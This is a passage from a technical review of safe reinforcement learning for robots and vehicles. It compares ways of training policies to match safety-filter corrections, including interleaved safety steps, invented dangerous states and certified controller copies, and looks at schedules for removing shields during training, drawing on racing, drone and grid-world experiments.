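Storing the correction made both versions of PPO worse and slightly improved the reward of the other three algorithms. The contrast was sharper on a pendulum, where the filter went from never intervening to intervening on 76% of steps for PPO with continuous actions, but never intervened for the off-policy algorithms either way. On the quadrotor, PPO did worse still when the filter replaced unsafe proposals with random safe actions, with interventions rising from 23% to 86% for continuous actions and from 2% to 82% for discrete ones. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that random replacements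 lie further from the proposal than projections do, so the policy is less likely to have chosen them itself. They recommend storing corrections only with off-policy algorithms.

Storing the filter's corrected action barely changed how often TD3 and SAC triggered the filter, so it does little by itself to make a filter unnecessary. The benchmark did not test the agents without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues did run such tests on spacecraft-docking agents, some of which they had also trained with the corrected action.

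### The error left by a weighted loss

A weighted sum of task loss and squared distance leaves the policy slightly over the limit, for the same reason as a squared reward penalty when the filter doesn't act: the squared distance has zero slope at the boundary. Suppose a demonstrator drives at 2 m/s where the limit is 0.5 m/s. For speeds above the limit, the combined loss is

½(v − 2)² + (w/2)(v − 0.5)²

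At the minimum, the pull towards the demonstrator equals the pull towards the limit, so 2 − v = w(v − 0.5), which gives

v = 0.5 + 1.5/(1 + w)

The policy settles at 0.636 m/s for w = 10, 0.515 for w = 100 and 0.5015 for w = 1,000.

Cao and Borrelli prove the general version. Unless the task loss happens to have zero slope at the best safe policy, no finite weight makes that policy a resting point of training. Wherever training does come to rest, the distance from the safe set is

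size of the task gradient / w

so the error shrinks in proportion to 1/w as long as the gradient stays bounded.

Raising w reduces the error but requires smaller steps. In this example, gradient descent is stable only if the step size is below 2/(1 + w), which is about 0.002 at w = 1,000. At that step size, the policy's error in states where the demonstrations are already safe would take about 350 steps to halve, compared with about four at w = 10. An engineer could raise w gradually during training, but would then have to schedule both w and the step size.

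A safety margin in the training filter can compensate for the error instead. If the filter limits speed to 0.4 m/s and w is 100, the policy settles at 0.416 m/s, which is safe but 17% slower than necessary. At w = 10 the same margin is too small, and the policy settles at 0.545 m/s, which is above the safe limit.

As with the reward penalty, using the distance itself instead of its square would remove the error if w is large enough. But the gradient of the distance doesn't shrink near the boundary, so steps of a fixed size would jump back and forth across it.

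### Alternating task steps with safety steps

Cao and Borrelli's interleaved algorithm trains a policy to imitate demonstrations that may be unsafe. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Take one gradient step, of size η, on the imitation loss.
2. Run the filter on the policy's new outputs at the training states to get safe targets.
3. Take K gradient steps, of size β, on the squared distance to those targets.

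The number of safety steps, K, grows slowly. In iteration t, counting from zero, K is c·log(t + 2), rounded up, where the engineer chooses the constant c. With c = 1, the first iteration has one safety step and the 200th has six.

For the robot with the 2 m/s demonstrator, suppose η = 0.1 and each safety step halves the distance to the limit. Starting from 0.5 m/s, an imitation step raises the speed to 0.65 m/s. Five safety steps cut the excess from 0.15 to about 0.005 m/s, and ten would cut it to about 0.00015 m/s. Reaching that last figure with the weighted loss would require a weight of about 10,000 and correspondingly small steps, whereas adding safety steps doesn't require changing either step size.

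A constant K would leave a small constant error, because every imitation step pushes the policy out of the safe set again. K has to grow for the error to vanish, but logarithmic growth is enough because each safety step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error.

The algorithm has two variants. One computes the targets once per iteration and holds them fixed throughout the block of safety steps, while the other reruns the filter to update them before every safety step. Updating the targets takes more computation but prevents a failure that can occur when they are fixed. For example, the limited network from earlier outputs one speed for two states, 0.3 m and 0.5 m from the wall. If an imitation step takes that speed to 0.6 m/s, the targets are 0.3 and 0.5 m/s. With fixed targets, the safety steps settle on 0.4 m/s, which is still above the 0.3 m/s target, and adding more steps to the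 block doesn't lower it.

With refreshed targets, the filter returns 0.4 m/s unchanged at 0.5 m from the wall because that speed is safe there. The only remaining error is at 0.3 m, so the next steps lower the speed to 0.35, then 0.325, and on towards 0.3 m/s, which is safe in both states. The robot then drives more slowly than it needs to at 0.5 m, which this network cannot avoid.

### What the theorems guarantee

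Cao and Borrelli analyze the policy as a list of its outputs at the training states. If each output could move independently, the algorithm would be projected gradient descent, a standard method that takes a gradient step on the task objective and then moves to the nearest safe point. In a neural network, all the outputs depend on the same weights, so correcting one also changes others. Their theorems describe how much of this interference the method can tolerate. They assume a fixed set of training states, convex sets of safe actions and exact projections.

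With fixed targets, the guarantee requires that the network can reproduce the targets exactly. Each safety step must also reduce the remaining error by at least some constant factor. The outputs then approach the safe set as training continues.

With refreshed targets, each safety step must move the network's outputs mostly in the right direction, but the network no longer has to match every target. Cao and Borrelli split each step's effect into a part that points straight at the targets and a remainder, and κ_S is the largest ratio of the remainder's size to the direct part's. If κ_S stays below 1 and progress meets a minimum rate, the outputs again approach the safe set.

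The theorems also limit how much imitation quality the policy loses. Let d be the distance of the demonstrations from the safe set, and let κ be the relative stray effect of the imitation steps. With refreshed targets, the policy's eventual distance from the best safe outputs is at most

d (κ + κ_S) / (1 − κ − κ_S)

provided κ + κ_S is below 1. If the demonstrations are already safe, d is zero and the policy converges to them. Otherwise the bound can be loose. A policy that copied the unsafe demonstrations perfectly would be exactly d away from the best safe outputs, so the bound improves on plain copying only if κ + κ_S is below one half.

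The theorems apply only to the training states. They don't limit the policy's output in any other state, even one that lies between two training states. Adding training states makes the policy less likely to encounter an unfamiliar state, but it doesn't extend the proof to unfamiliar states.

### A test with a known best answer

Cao and Borrelli tried the method on a double integrator, which is like a frictionless cart that the policy accelerates or brakes. The task was to stop the cart at position 14 while keeping its position and speed between −15 and 15 and its acceleration between −1 and 1. In each state, the network planned 20 accelerations covering two seconds, and the cart carried out the first before the network planned again. To be safe, a plan had to keep position and speed between −14 and 14, leaving a margin of 1, and end in a state from which the cart could stay within those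 limits indefinitely.

This problem is simple enough to compute the best safe plan exactly, but the network never saw that plan during training. The experimenters measured distance between plans in a way that reflects the task cost, so the safe plan nearest to the lowest-cost unconstrained plan is also the best safe plan. This removes the mismatch between the nearest and best safe plans that Gros and colleagues describe.

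The networks trained on 2,000 states. Those using the weighted loss took 4,000 gradient steps, or 12,000 when w = 0. The interleaved networks, which used refreshed targets, trained for 200 iterations. The table shows averages over three seeds, with the filter off.

| Training | Gradient steps | Distance from best safe plans | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task cost only (w = 0) | 12,000 | 4.24 | 58% |
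| Weighted loss, w = 10 | 4,000 | 0.39 | 49% |
| Weighted loss, w = 30 | 4,000 | 0.16 | 24% |
| Weighted loss, w = 100 | 4,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Weighted loss, w = 300 | 4,000 | 0.13 | 2% |
| Weighted loss, w = 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.19 | 1% |
| Interleaved, c = 1 | 1,200 | 0.18 | 0% |
| Interleaved, c = 2 | 2,000 | 0.15 | 1% |
| Interleaved, c = 4 | 3,800 | 0.14 | 0% |

Training with the weighted loss at w = 100 came closest to the best safe plans, but 10% of episodes broke a limit. The interleaved network with c = 1 was further from those plans and had no violations. A weighted loss leaves its error on the unsafe side of the boundary, so violations can be frequent even when the average distance from the best safe plans is small. Raising w to 1,000 nearly eliminated violations, but the distance rose again because training slowed.

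The constant c was much easier to choose than w. All three values of c gave at most 1% violations, and c = 1 took less than a third as many gradient steps as the weighted loss. With only three seeds, the differences between 0%, 1% and 2% mean little.

The networks in the table were trained with Adam, which adapts its step sizes, whereas the theory assumes plain gradient descent. With plain gradient descent, the weighted loss stalled at distances between 0.5 and 1.1, while interleaving reached 0.41, 0.24 and 0.16 as c rose from 1 to 4.

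The table shows that interleaving beats a weighted loss, but it doesn't compare interleaving with the simplest form of distillation. In this example, filtering the lowest-cost plan for each training state would give the best safe plans directly, and a network could clone them. Cao and Borrelli do include cloned, filtered demonstrations in their racing experiments.

### When only a few states need correcting

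The cart was a favorable case because the unconstrained plan was unsafe in about 70% of the training states. Many filters intervene far less often, so Cao and Borrelli also trained a network to output a single acceleration and imitate a standard linear controller whose output was clipped to the allowed range. In that test, only 1.5% of the states, or about 30 out of 2,000, needed a correction.

Extra safety steps no longer brought this network closer to the best safe actions. More than 93% of the change they caused, measured as squared distance, was in states that needed no correction. Because all outputs share the same weights, slowing the cart in 30 states also altered its behavior in many of the other 1,970, where the original action was fine.

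These numbers make κ_S at least √0.93, or about 0.96. Even if κ_S were 0.96, the theorem would guarantee at most a 4% reduction in the remaining error per safety step. The bound on imitation quality would be 24 times d, far worse than copying the demonstrations outright. Cao and Borrelli report that in practice the condition failed altogether and training stalled.

More safety steps cannot fix this, because each one causes the same side effects. For future work, Cao and Borrelli suggest network designs that confine a correction to the states that need it. Corrections were also sparse in their racing experiments, but interleaving still made the simulated car safer. They attribute the improvement to the data the policy collected during training, which the theorems do not cover.

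## Violations and lap times of policies trained on corrected actions

The fastest line round a race track runs close to its edges, so small errors in a copied action can put the car off the track. Cao and Borrelli tested interleaving on a simulated car on an L-shaped track. The policy, a network with three hidden layers of 128 units, received the car's full state and chose a new action every 0.1 s. It learned from a predictive controller that plans for fast progress along the track. This expert was fast but broke the limits in 31 of 120 test episodes.

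The training data came from DAgger, a form of imitation learning in which the policy and the expert share the driving, and the expert labels every state with the action it would have taken there. The expert's share of the driving started at 100% and was multiplied by 0.99 each epoch, falling to about 5% after 300 epochs. Later data therefore came mostly from states the policy reached through its own driving.

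The filter chose among 57 candidate actions and used a track narrowed by 2 cm. In each training update, it corrected the policy's outputs at 16 states, half from the current batch of data and half from a fixed bank. For the final test, Cao and Borrelli removed the filter and started each trained policy from 120 different states. Each episode lasted 12 laps or 80 seconds. An episode counted as a violation if the car strayed more than 0.55 m from the centreline or turned more than 90 degrees from the track's direction. Lap times include only laps completed before the first violation.

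### Results of the race

All rows except the second are filter-off tests. In the interleaved runs, w multiplies the size of each safety step.

| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Mean lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 (26%) | 5.171 s |
| Expert with the filter on | none | 5.219 s |
| Imitation of the expert | 55 of 360 (15%) | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (7%) | 5.189 s |
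| Weighted loss, w = 10 | 149 of 720 (21%) | 5.209 s |
| Weighted loss, w = 10, as many filter calls as interleaving | 41 of 720 (6%) | 5.192 s |
| Weighted loss, w adjusted in training, ending near 4.4 | 56 of 360 (16%) | 5.201 s |
| Weighted loss, w adjusted in training, ending near 19 | 46 of 360 (13%) | 5.178 s |
| Interleaved, w = 10, fixed targets | 44 of 720 (6%) | 5.142 s |
| Interleaved, w = 10, refreshed targets | 7 of 720 (1%) | 5.139 s |

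Copying the filtered expert led to fewer than half as many violations as plain imitation. However, one episode in 15 still ended in a violation, even though every label was safe and the filtered expert itself had no violations. Copying the filtered expert also added 0.045 s per lap.

Refreshed interleaving had far fewer violations than plain imitation, and all seven came from two of the six seeds. The two methods' lap times differed by less than the spread between seeds. Refreshed interleaving was also 0.08 s per lap faster than the filtered expert, or almost a second over 12 laps.

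Two of the weighted-loss runs adjusted w automatically with a primal-dual method, which raises w as long as the filter is still correcting actions. This did no better than a weight fixed by hand. When Cao and Borrelli reduced the step size to the theoretically recommended value for w = 10, the policy barely learned to drive and had violations in 271 of 360 episodes.

The fairest of these baselines is the weighted loss with as many filter calls as interleaving, since extra calls alone cut the weighted loss's violations from 21% to 6%. Interleaving still had about a sixth as many violations as this baseline (p = 0.009 in a permutation test on the counts per seed, which allows for episodes from one policy tending to fail together). Some of the gap may be due to the optimiser used for the safety part, which was Adam for the weighted loss and plain gradient descent for interleaving.

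With interleaved training, both the number of safety steps and the fresh targets mattered. With one safety step per batch, violations remained in 84 of 720 episodes. With a constant seven steps, they remained in 9 of 360, close to the result of the logarithmic schedule, so increasing the number of steps had no clear benefit over 300 epochs.

### Sensitivity to the safety weight

A weight of 10 is a poor choice for the weighted loss, so Cao and Borrelli also compared the methods at other values.

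| w | Weighted loss, violations | Weighted loss, lap time | Interleaved, violations | Interleaved, lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 5.149 s | 8.1% | 5.139 s |
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 5.136 s | 13.9% | 5.146 s |
| 1 | 11.7% | 5.159 s | 16.1% | 5.151 s |
| 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s | 1.0% | 5.139 s |
| 100 | 18.9% | 5.203 s | 1.7% | 5.137 s |

At the best weight w, policies trained with the weighted loss lapped as fast as those trained with interleaving but had about six times as many violations. Raising w beyond 0.1 made them slower and less safe. Noise may be part of the reason. The filter corrected only about one in 15 of the states it checked, so a typical update contained a single correction, and a high w made the update depend heavily on that one state.

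Interleaving's lap times hardly changed across a ten-thousandfold range of w. Cao and Borrelli conclude that its weight only has to be large enough. Such a weight is easier to find than a narrow optimum, but an engineer with a different car would still have to find out how large is enough. At w = 1 and below, interleaving was no safer than the weighted loss, with 137 violations in 1,080 episodes against 98.

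The 1% figure probably understates the violation rate at w = 10 slightly. The first sweep ran three seeds at that weight and none produced a violation. Cao and Borrelli then added three more. If they singled out w = 10 partly because of the first result, the added seeds give a better estimate. Those seeds had 7 violations in 360 episodes, or 1.9%, close to the 1.7% at w = 100.

### The states collected during training

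The safety steps worked better than the theory behind them predicts. Between 88% and 95% of the change they caused fell on states that needed no correction. Most of the change also fell on such states in the linear-controller test where interleaving stalled.

To find the source of the improvement, Cao and Borrelli trained new policies on the final datasets from finished runs, using plain imitation without a filter or safety steps. Policies trained on data from an interleaved run with seven safety steps had violations in 13 of 360 episodes and a lap time of 5.139 s. The original interleaved policies had violations in 9 of 360 episodes. New policies trained on data from a plain imitation run had violations in 110 of 360.

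That last figure is twice the 55 of 360 for the original plain imitation policies, so retraining from scratch carries some risk. But changing only the dataset changed the violation rate more than eightfold. The labels in both datasets came from the same unfiltered expert, so the datasets differed only in their states. The safety steps are largest in the early epochs, when the dataset is filling up. They steer the car onto safer lines, where the expert's own actions are safer to copy.

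It isn't clear how far this explains the weighted loss's failures, because Cao and Borrelli didn't retrain on its datasets. They also didn't try interleaving on a fixed dataset from plain imitation, which would have shown how much the safety steps achieve when they can't influence the data.

When a policy is distilled from a fixed dataset, such as a log of human driving, the safety steps can change what it does in the recorded states, but they can't add the states that a safer policy would have visited. With corrections this sparse, an engineer working from a log has little reason to expect a violation rate near 1%. However, the retrained policies got most of the benefit from a fixed dataset and the simplest possible loss, so someone who can still choose what to record may gain more from recording the right states than from a better way of combining two losses.

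*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a network to imitate a barrier filter using camera images, and it collects data on a similar principle. The training data include runs in which the robot executed its policy's own actions and runs in which it executed the filtered ones, to cover the states that each produces. The deployed robot still relies on a filter, as the network takes the policy's proposed action as an input and corrects it at every step.

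### The cost of training

Interleaving moves the filter's computation from the car to the training computer. With the logarithmic schedule, the racing policy took 6.4 safety steps per batch on average. Each step called the filter at 16 states, so a batch needed about 100 calls, compared with 16 for the ordinary weighted loss. Each call may have to simulate 57 candidate manoeuvres for 15 steps each, so a batch can require nearly 90,000 simulated steps. Filtering a full dataset of 40,000 demonstrations once would take as many calls as about 400 batches of interleaving.

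Training also leads to crashes. Before epoch 90, nearly every episode checked without the filter ended in a violation, with every method Cao and Borrelli used. By then the policy was already doing more than half of the driving. A real car would need some protection while collecting such data, and that protection would change which states the car visited.

### Making up dangerous states

Gadipudi and colleagues avoid that problem by generating dangerous states artificially, so no robot has to visit them. For each update, their algorithm assembles 256 arrangements of robots and obstacles. In 40% of them, it places robots within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or another robot and points them towards it. The rest come from recorded data, half of them with random shifts in position and speed. A simple goal-seeking controller proposes an action in each arrangement, the filter corrects it, and the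 policy is trained to output the corrected action.

Policies trained this way, which sensed only their surroundings, had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three robots and the filter off. In the hardest scenes, with three robots and four obstacles, 93.4% of the robots reached their goals. Without the invented states, 99.9% did, but robots collided in 8.0% of episodes. The lower success rate seems to come mostly from how conservative the filter is, since only 95% of robots reached their goals in these scenes with the filter on.

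Policies that observed the whole arena were no safer than the local-sensing policies. They collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the same scenes because they cut through narrow gaps between obstacles, while the local-sensing policies waited.

Gadipudi and colleagues also varied w, which here is the weight on the distillation loss. The table shows the effect on robots with momentum and local sensing.

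| w | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals reached, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 97.9% | 36.0% |
| 25 | 0% | 94.7% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 93.3% | 1.3% |

In the three-robot scenes, w = 10 clearly works best, since it is no less safe than the default of 50 and gains 4.5 points in goals reached. The ranking reverses in the sixteen-robot scenes, which none of the policies had trained on. A filter-off test in familiar scenes can therefore miss a difference that matters in unfamiliar ones.

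The policies also flew real Crazyflie drones, three or five at a time, without a filter. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other, two drones touched in a tight opening between obstacles. Their measured paths followed the commands closely, so the policy was at fault, not the flight control.

Distillation contributes substantially to these results, as a drone in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) illustrates. Its network was trained with a safety layer correcting its output but was not trained to match the corrections. When the layer was bypassed, the drone entered a turn too fast and hit the far wall.

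### Learning the safe set from failures

Inventing a state is easy when the policy observes distances and velocities. It is much harder when the policy observes a camera image, and a filter that needs the car's exact state can't run on the image either. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, use the exact state only in training. One network learns to predict the car's next state and another learns the probability that this state is safe. The policy then minimises the imitation loss plus

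−w · log(estimated probability that the next state is safe)

The penalty adds 0.01w when the estimate is 99% and 0.69w when it is 50%. Unlike a squared distance to the nearest safe action, it is already positive before the policy reaches the boundary, which should encourage some margin.

The labels for the safety network come from the car's own runs. Every state on a successful run counts as safe. A state on a failed run counts as unsafe unless safe states surround it, because a car that crashes in the third corner may have driven the first two safely. The method therefore needs no filter, but the car has to crash in some runs to produce the unsafe labels.

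In the hardest of three simulated tests, the policy raced using a front camera and velocity measurements. Within 80 epochs it could complete 50 laps in a row, while a policy trained by plain imitation never completed more than ten. Its laps took 5.665 s on average, 18% longer than the expert's 4.805 s. Much of that gap probably comes from using the camera, because when the policy received the full state instead, its average lap time was similar to those of the expert and of plain imitation.

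These results provide less evidence about safety than the later racing experiment does, because Cao and colleagues ran every test from the same starting state and stopped training once a policy had completed 50 laps for the second time. With the camera, performance repeatedly peaked at around 100 epochs, and they advise against training longer to improve it. The tests show that training can produce a policy that laps reliably from one place on the track, but they do not measure how often it would fail from others.

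### Copying a safe controller with a guarantee

None of these methods can guarantee anything about states that training did not cover. Control engineers have studied this problem in networks that copy a complete model predictive controller, which plans ahead as a predictive filter does but does not start from a policy's proposal. The copy is useful because it is fast, but *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) warns that an unmodified copy "will in general not satisfy the constraints".

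Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, make room for the copying error before training begins. They tighten the controller's limits so that the machine stays safe even if every command is wrong by up to a chosen amount. After training, they simulate the network from n random starting states and count the runs in which its error stays below that amount at every step. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the true share of such runs is, with confidence 1 − δ, at least

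observed share − √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

If the result is too low, they simulate more runs or train again. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still uses this cycle of tightening, training and checking.

Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, applied the check to a power tool whose hammer must not hit the end of its groove. The original controller took 116 ms per decision on a desktop processor, but the tool needs one every millisecond. The network took 0.24 ms. It stayed within 2% of the controller's output throughout 97.99% of 35,000 simulated runs. At 99% confidence the formula subtracts 0.87 points, which leaves 97.1%, just above their target of 97%.

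That figure measures how closely the network copies the controller, and so measures safety only indirectly. The wrench's controller can exceed its limits with a penalty, and its design leaves no margin for a 2% error, so copying it closely doesn't guarantee a safe run. A run that deviates from the controller may also be safe. In a simulation of 40 hammer blows, the network stayed within the groove, while the tool's usual speed controller repeatedly did not. On the real tool, both stayed within the limit in a test with moderate resistance.

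Higher targets are hard to reach because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes a copy of a controller that ran 200 times faster than the original. The copy worked well in practice, but its designers had trouble getting it to pass the check at high probabilities.

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the statistical check with a bound for every state. If neither the controller's output nor the network's can change faster than some known rate as the state changes, then

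error at any state ≤ error at a nearby training state + (controller's rate + network's rate) × distance between the two states

provided the controller's output varies smoothly between them. The training states then only have to lie close enough together. In a simulated chemical reactor, the design tolerated a command error of 0.05 and allowed 0.01 of it at the training states. The two rates were about 3.15 and 3.5, so every state had to be within 0.04/6.65, or 0.006, of a training state.

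The finished network broke no limits in 100 test runs and was 35 times faster than the controller. Its largest error was 0.0009, so the bound was very conservative. The bound also depends on the controller's rate of change, which Alsmeier and colleagues estimated numerically at 10,000 points, and it would be invalid if the controller were steeper somewhere between those points.

The larger obstacle is the number of training states. The reactor has four state variables and needed 6.4 million training states, or about 50 values per variable. At the same density, a race car with six state variables would need about 16 billion.

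## Switching the filter off in part of the training rollouts

Distillation can only teach a policy about states that someone chose to include in the training data. If the filter is off in some of the training rollouts, the policy finds dangerous states by itself and crashes in some of them.

The simplest version tosses a weighted coin before each episode. With probability p the filter stays on for the whole episode. Otherwise the machine carries out whatever the policy proposes. Training then maximizes

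p × (expected return with the filter) + (1 − p) × (expected return without it)

At p = 1 this is ordinary training behind a filter, and at p = 0 it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The filtered episodes give an untrained policy a chance to succeed. In a small maze with traps tested by Carr and colleagues, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. The unfiltered episodes add real penalties for unsafe actions and states the policy reaches only without the filter, both of which filtered training lacks.

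Unfiltered episodes also tend to be short if a crash ends them. At p = 0.5, with the episode lengths from the maze, only about 20% of training steps would come from unfiltered episodes. If the simulator allows it, letting episodes continue after a violation avoids this. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did so with their drone, because ending episodes at a violation kept their unfiltered policies from converging.

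### Why a small unfiltered share may not be enough

Take a careful policy that earns 42 points per episode with or without the filter, and a reckless one that earns 50 points with the filter but loses 30 without it because it crashes. The reckless policy averages 80p − 30 points, so it beats the careful one whenever p is above 0.9. In general, the careful policy wins only if

1 − p > g / (g + l)

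where g is what recklessness gains with the filter on (here 8 points) and l is what it costs with the filter off (here 72). Action aliasing keeps g small, but exploration noise can make it positive, as it did for the robot near the wall.

Even where the careful policy scores higher on the objective in expectation, training has to learn this from samples. At p = 0.99, a batch of 100 episodes contains one unfiltered episode on average, and 37% of batches contain none. If the policy crashes in 5% of its unfiltered episodes, training includes one such crash about every 2,000 episodes. Weighting the unfiltered returns more heavily would change the balance between the two terms, but the policy would still be learning from the same few crashes.

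### Drawing the filter at every step

The coin toss can also happen at every step, which trains the policy for a robot whose filter cuts out intermittently rather than one whose filter is on or off for the whole episode. Suppose the robot starts 0.5 m from the wall and always proposes 2 m/s, with a = 1 per second, steps of 0.1 s and p = 0.99. With one toss per episode, it crashes in 1% of episodes. With a toss at every step, the filter first lets the robot move to within 0.2 m of the wall, and from then on a single unfiltered step causes a crash. Over 100 steps, about 60% of episodes end in a crash.

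Tossing at every step therefore produces more crashes for the same p, and each crash comes soon after the action that caused it, which makes it easier to learn from. But the policy hardly ever drives for long without the filter. At p = 0.5, the chance that the filter stays off for the next 20 steps is about one in a million, so errors that build up slowly rarely develop. The policy can also learn to rely on the filter. If it gets into trouble and the filter has five steps in which it could still prevent a crash, the filter intervenes 97% of the time in training but never in a filter-off test.

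Switching the filter off for whole episodes is the better choice for making it redundant, because the second term of the objective is then exactly what a filter-off test measures. However, a policy with memory might infer from its own motion whether the filter is on, and propose unsafe actions only when it is. This would be harmless in a filter-off test as long as the policy behaves safely until it has inferred that the filter is off.

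### Constant mixes, sudden removal and gradual removal

With p fixed at 0.5 or 0.9, half or a tenth of the first episodes run without the filter, when the policy is at its worst. Training also never optimizes the policy solely for operation without the filter, which is the designers' goal. A removal schedule starts with the filter always on (p = 1) and ends with it always off (p = 0), either in one jump or gradually.

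Removing the filter gradually reduces the total number of violations only if the policy learns more from each failure when failures come a few at a time. If every violation lowered the policy's violation rate by 1% of its current value, getting from 60% to 1% would take about 410 violations under any schedule, and a slow one would only spread them out. There is some reason to expect the policy to learn more from occasional failures. When most episodes in a batch succeed, they give the policy examples of what to do instead of the few behaviours that failed, whereas when most fail, the updates push it hard away from its recent behaviour, including the parts that were fine.

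Both schedules end in ordinary reinforcement learning, so once p reaches zero, only penalties in the task reward discourage violations. One of Carr and colleagues' problems, in which a rover must cross a grid without running out of energy, shows how this can go wrong. The shield sends the rover back to recharge before it strays too far. When episodes were very short, the shielded agent never reached its goal, while an unshielded one risked running out of energy, often reached the goal in under 13 steps and received more reward. Continued training without a shield would reinforce that risk-taking, though the advantage disappears with longer episodes.

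### Removing a shield in six grid worlds

Carr and colleagues ran the clearest test of removal schedules, on six small problems in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

| Problem | Task | Outcome to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Deliver a valuable rock | Collecting a dangerous rock |
| Refuel | Cross the grid, recharging on the way | Hitting an obstacle or running out of energy |
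| Evade | Reach an escape door | A faster robot catches the agent |
| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner | A patrolling robot catches the agent |
| Intercept | Meet another robot | The other robot leaves the grid first |
| Obstacle | Find the exit of a maze | Stepping on a trap |

The shield tracks every state the agent could be in, given what the agent has seen and done, and removes any action that could lead from one of those states to a position where safety is no longer certain. The problems have between 37 and 5,976 states, and computing a shield took at most three minutes.

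In the removal experiments, agents trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes. Carr and colleagues then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability p that fell from 1 to 0. They don't specify whether they randomly decided to apply the shield for each action or for each episode. The table gives violations for REINFORCE, a basic on-policy algorithm, averaged over the six problems.

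| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |

The paper's caption labels these numbers as violations "per episode" but also states that an episode can contain at most one. They must be totals over the 5,000 training episodes, so the unshielded agents broke the rules in 63% of those episodes. The totals after learning are possible only with at least 1,023 test episodes. If there were also 5,000 test episodes, the violation rates were 20% without a shield, 10% after sudden removal and 0.1% after gradual removal.

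Removing the shield suddenly helped less than the first column suggests. All 1,867 of the violations under this method fell in the last 4,000 episodes, a rate of 47%. The unshielded agents can't have had more than 1,000 violations in their first 1,000 episodes, so they had at least 2,153 in the last 4,000, or 54%. So a thousand episodes behind a shield taught the agents surprisingly little about staying safe without one. Carr and colleagues attribute this to agents trained this way relying too much on the shield and still having to learn which actions to avoid.

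The 27 violations under gradual removal are harder to interpret, because Carr and colleagues don't report how fast p fell. If it fell linearly over the remaining 4,000 episodes, the shield was off for about half of that time, and 27 violations would mean one in every 75 unshielded episodes. If it fell more slowly, the shield would account for more of the low count. The five violations after learning are better evidence, provided p had reached zero by then. But five is an average, and all 30 violations behind it could come from a single problem, whose violation rate would then be 0.6%.

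Still, sudden removal led to about 70 times as many violations during learning and 100 times as many afterwards. The shield's longer presence alone is unlikely to explain such large differences, which suggests that the agent learns more from failures when they come a few at a time.

The reward curves support the same conclusion. Carr and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that 1 is the best known result on each problem, then averaged them over all six problems. After sudden removal, agents still earned more than those that had never had a shield, because they had already found the rare rewards. After gradual removal, they earned about as much as agents that kept the shield. However, these averages include Avoid, where an agent that hides in a corner for the whole episode and never tries for the goal still scores 0.45.

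Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to robots. First, the agents in the reward curves received the shield's list of possible states as an input, even after the shield was removed. So although they no longer needed the shield's decisions, they still needed the environment model that produces the list. Second, the problems were hard mainly because the agents observed so little of the state. When Carr and colleagues revealed the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy on all six problems without a shield, so a removal schedule would have little to improve.

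In Evade, rare failures also give a weak training signal. The shield forbids even moves that are very unlikely to lead to a collision, so an agent that makes them without the shield is seldom caught and earns about the same reward as one that avoids them. No schedule for switching the shield off will quickly teach a policy to avoid such moves.

### Bringing the filter in late

A filter learned from experience may need the opposite schedule. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it as a shield. Before each action, the shield samples possible futures from the model (20 in the grid-world experiments) and overrides the action if the share containing a violation exceeds a threshold.

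Early in training the model is poor, and a poor shield can prevent it from improving. If the untrained network labels every state as unsafe, the shield interferes everywhere and the agent never collects the data that would correct the labels. He et al. therefore left the shield off for the first 10 episodes, applied it in every third episode up to the 20th and every second episode up to the 30th, and kept it on after that. In terms of the mixed objective, p rose from 0 to 1/3, then to 1/2, and finally to 1, with about 22 of the first 30 episodes unshielded.

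Over the first 100 episodes on a fixed grid, agents trained with this schedule consistently earned more reward than agents shielded from the start. The next table shows the results of full training on the same grid, averaged over five agents of each kind. The last row shows a shield that looks ahead in the simulator itself, so it needs no learning.

| Agent | Reward per test episode | Violations per test episode | Violations in training |
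|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 13,148 | 2.25 | 2,306 |
| Learned shield, brought in late | 15,067 | 0.30 | 1,262 |
| Shield with access to the simulator | 12,468 | 0 | 0 |

When the grid changed from episode to episode, the learned shield cut violations in training by only 8%, from 15,309 to 14,018, compared with 45% on the fixed grid. But in tests it cut them from 33.7 to 4.5 per episode. The shield stayed on in all of these tests, so they don't measure how safe the policy was without it.

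When He and colleagues compared the agents' learned models by eye, the model from the agent trained with the late shield predicted future frames best. They suggest that the agent with the perfect shield had trouble representing unsafe states because it had never been in one, a problem that bears on every filter. A designer who wanted to learn a filter and then make it redundant would probably have to leave it off at first, turn it on once the model is good enough, and then phase it out. He and colleagues didn't try phasing it out.

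### Diesel engines and satellite docking

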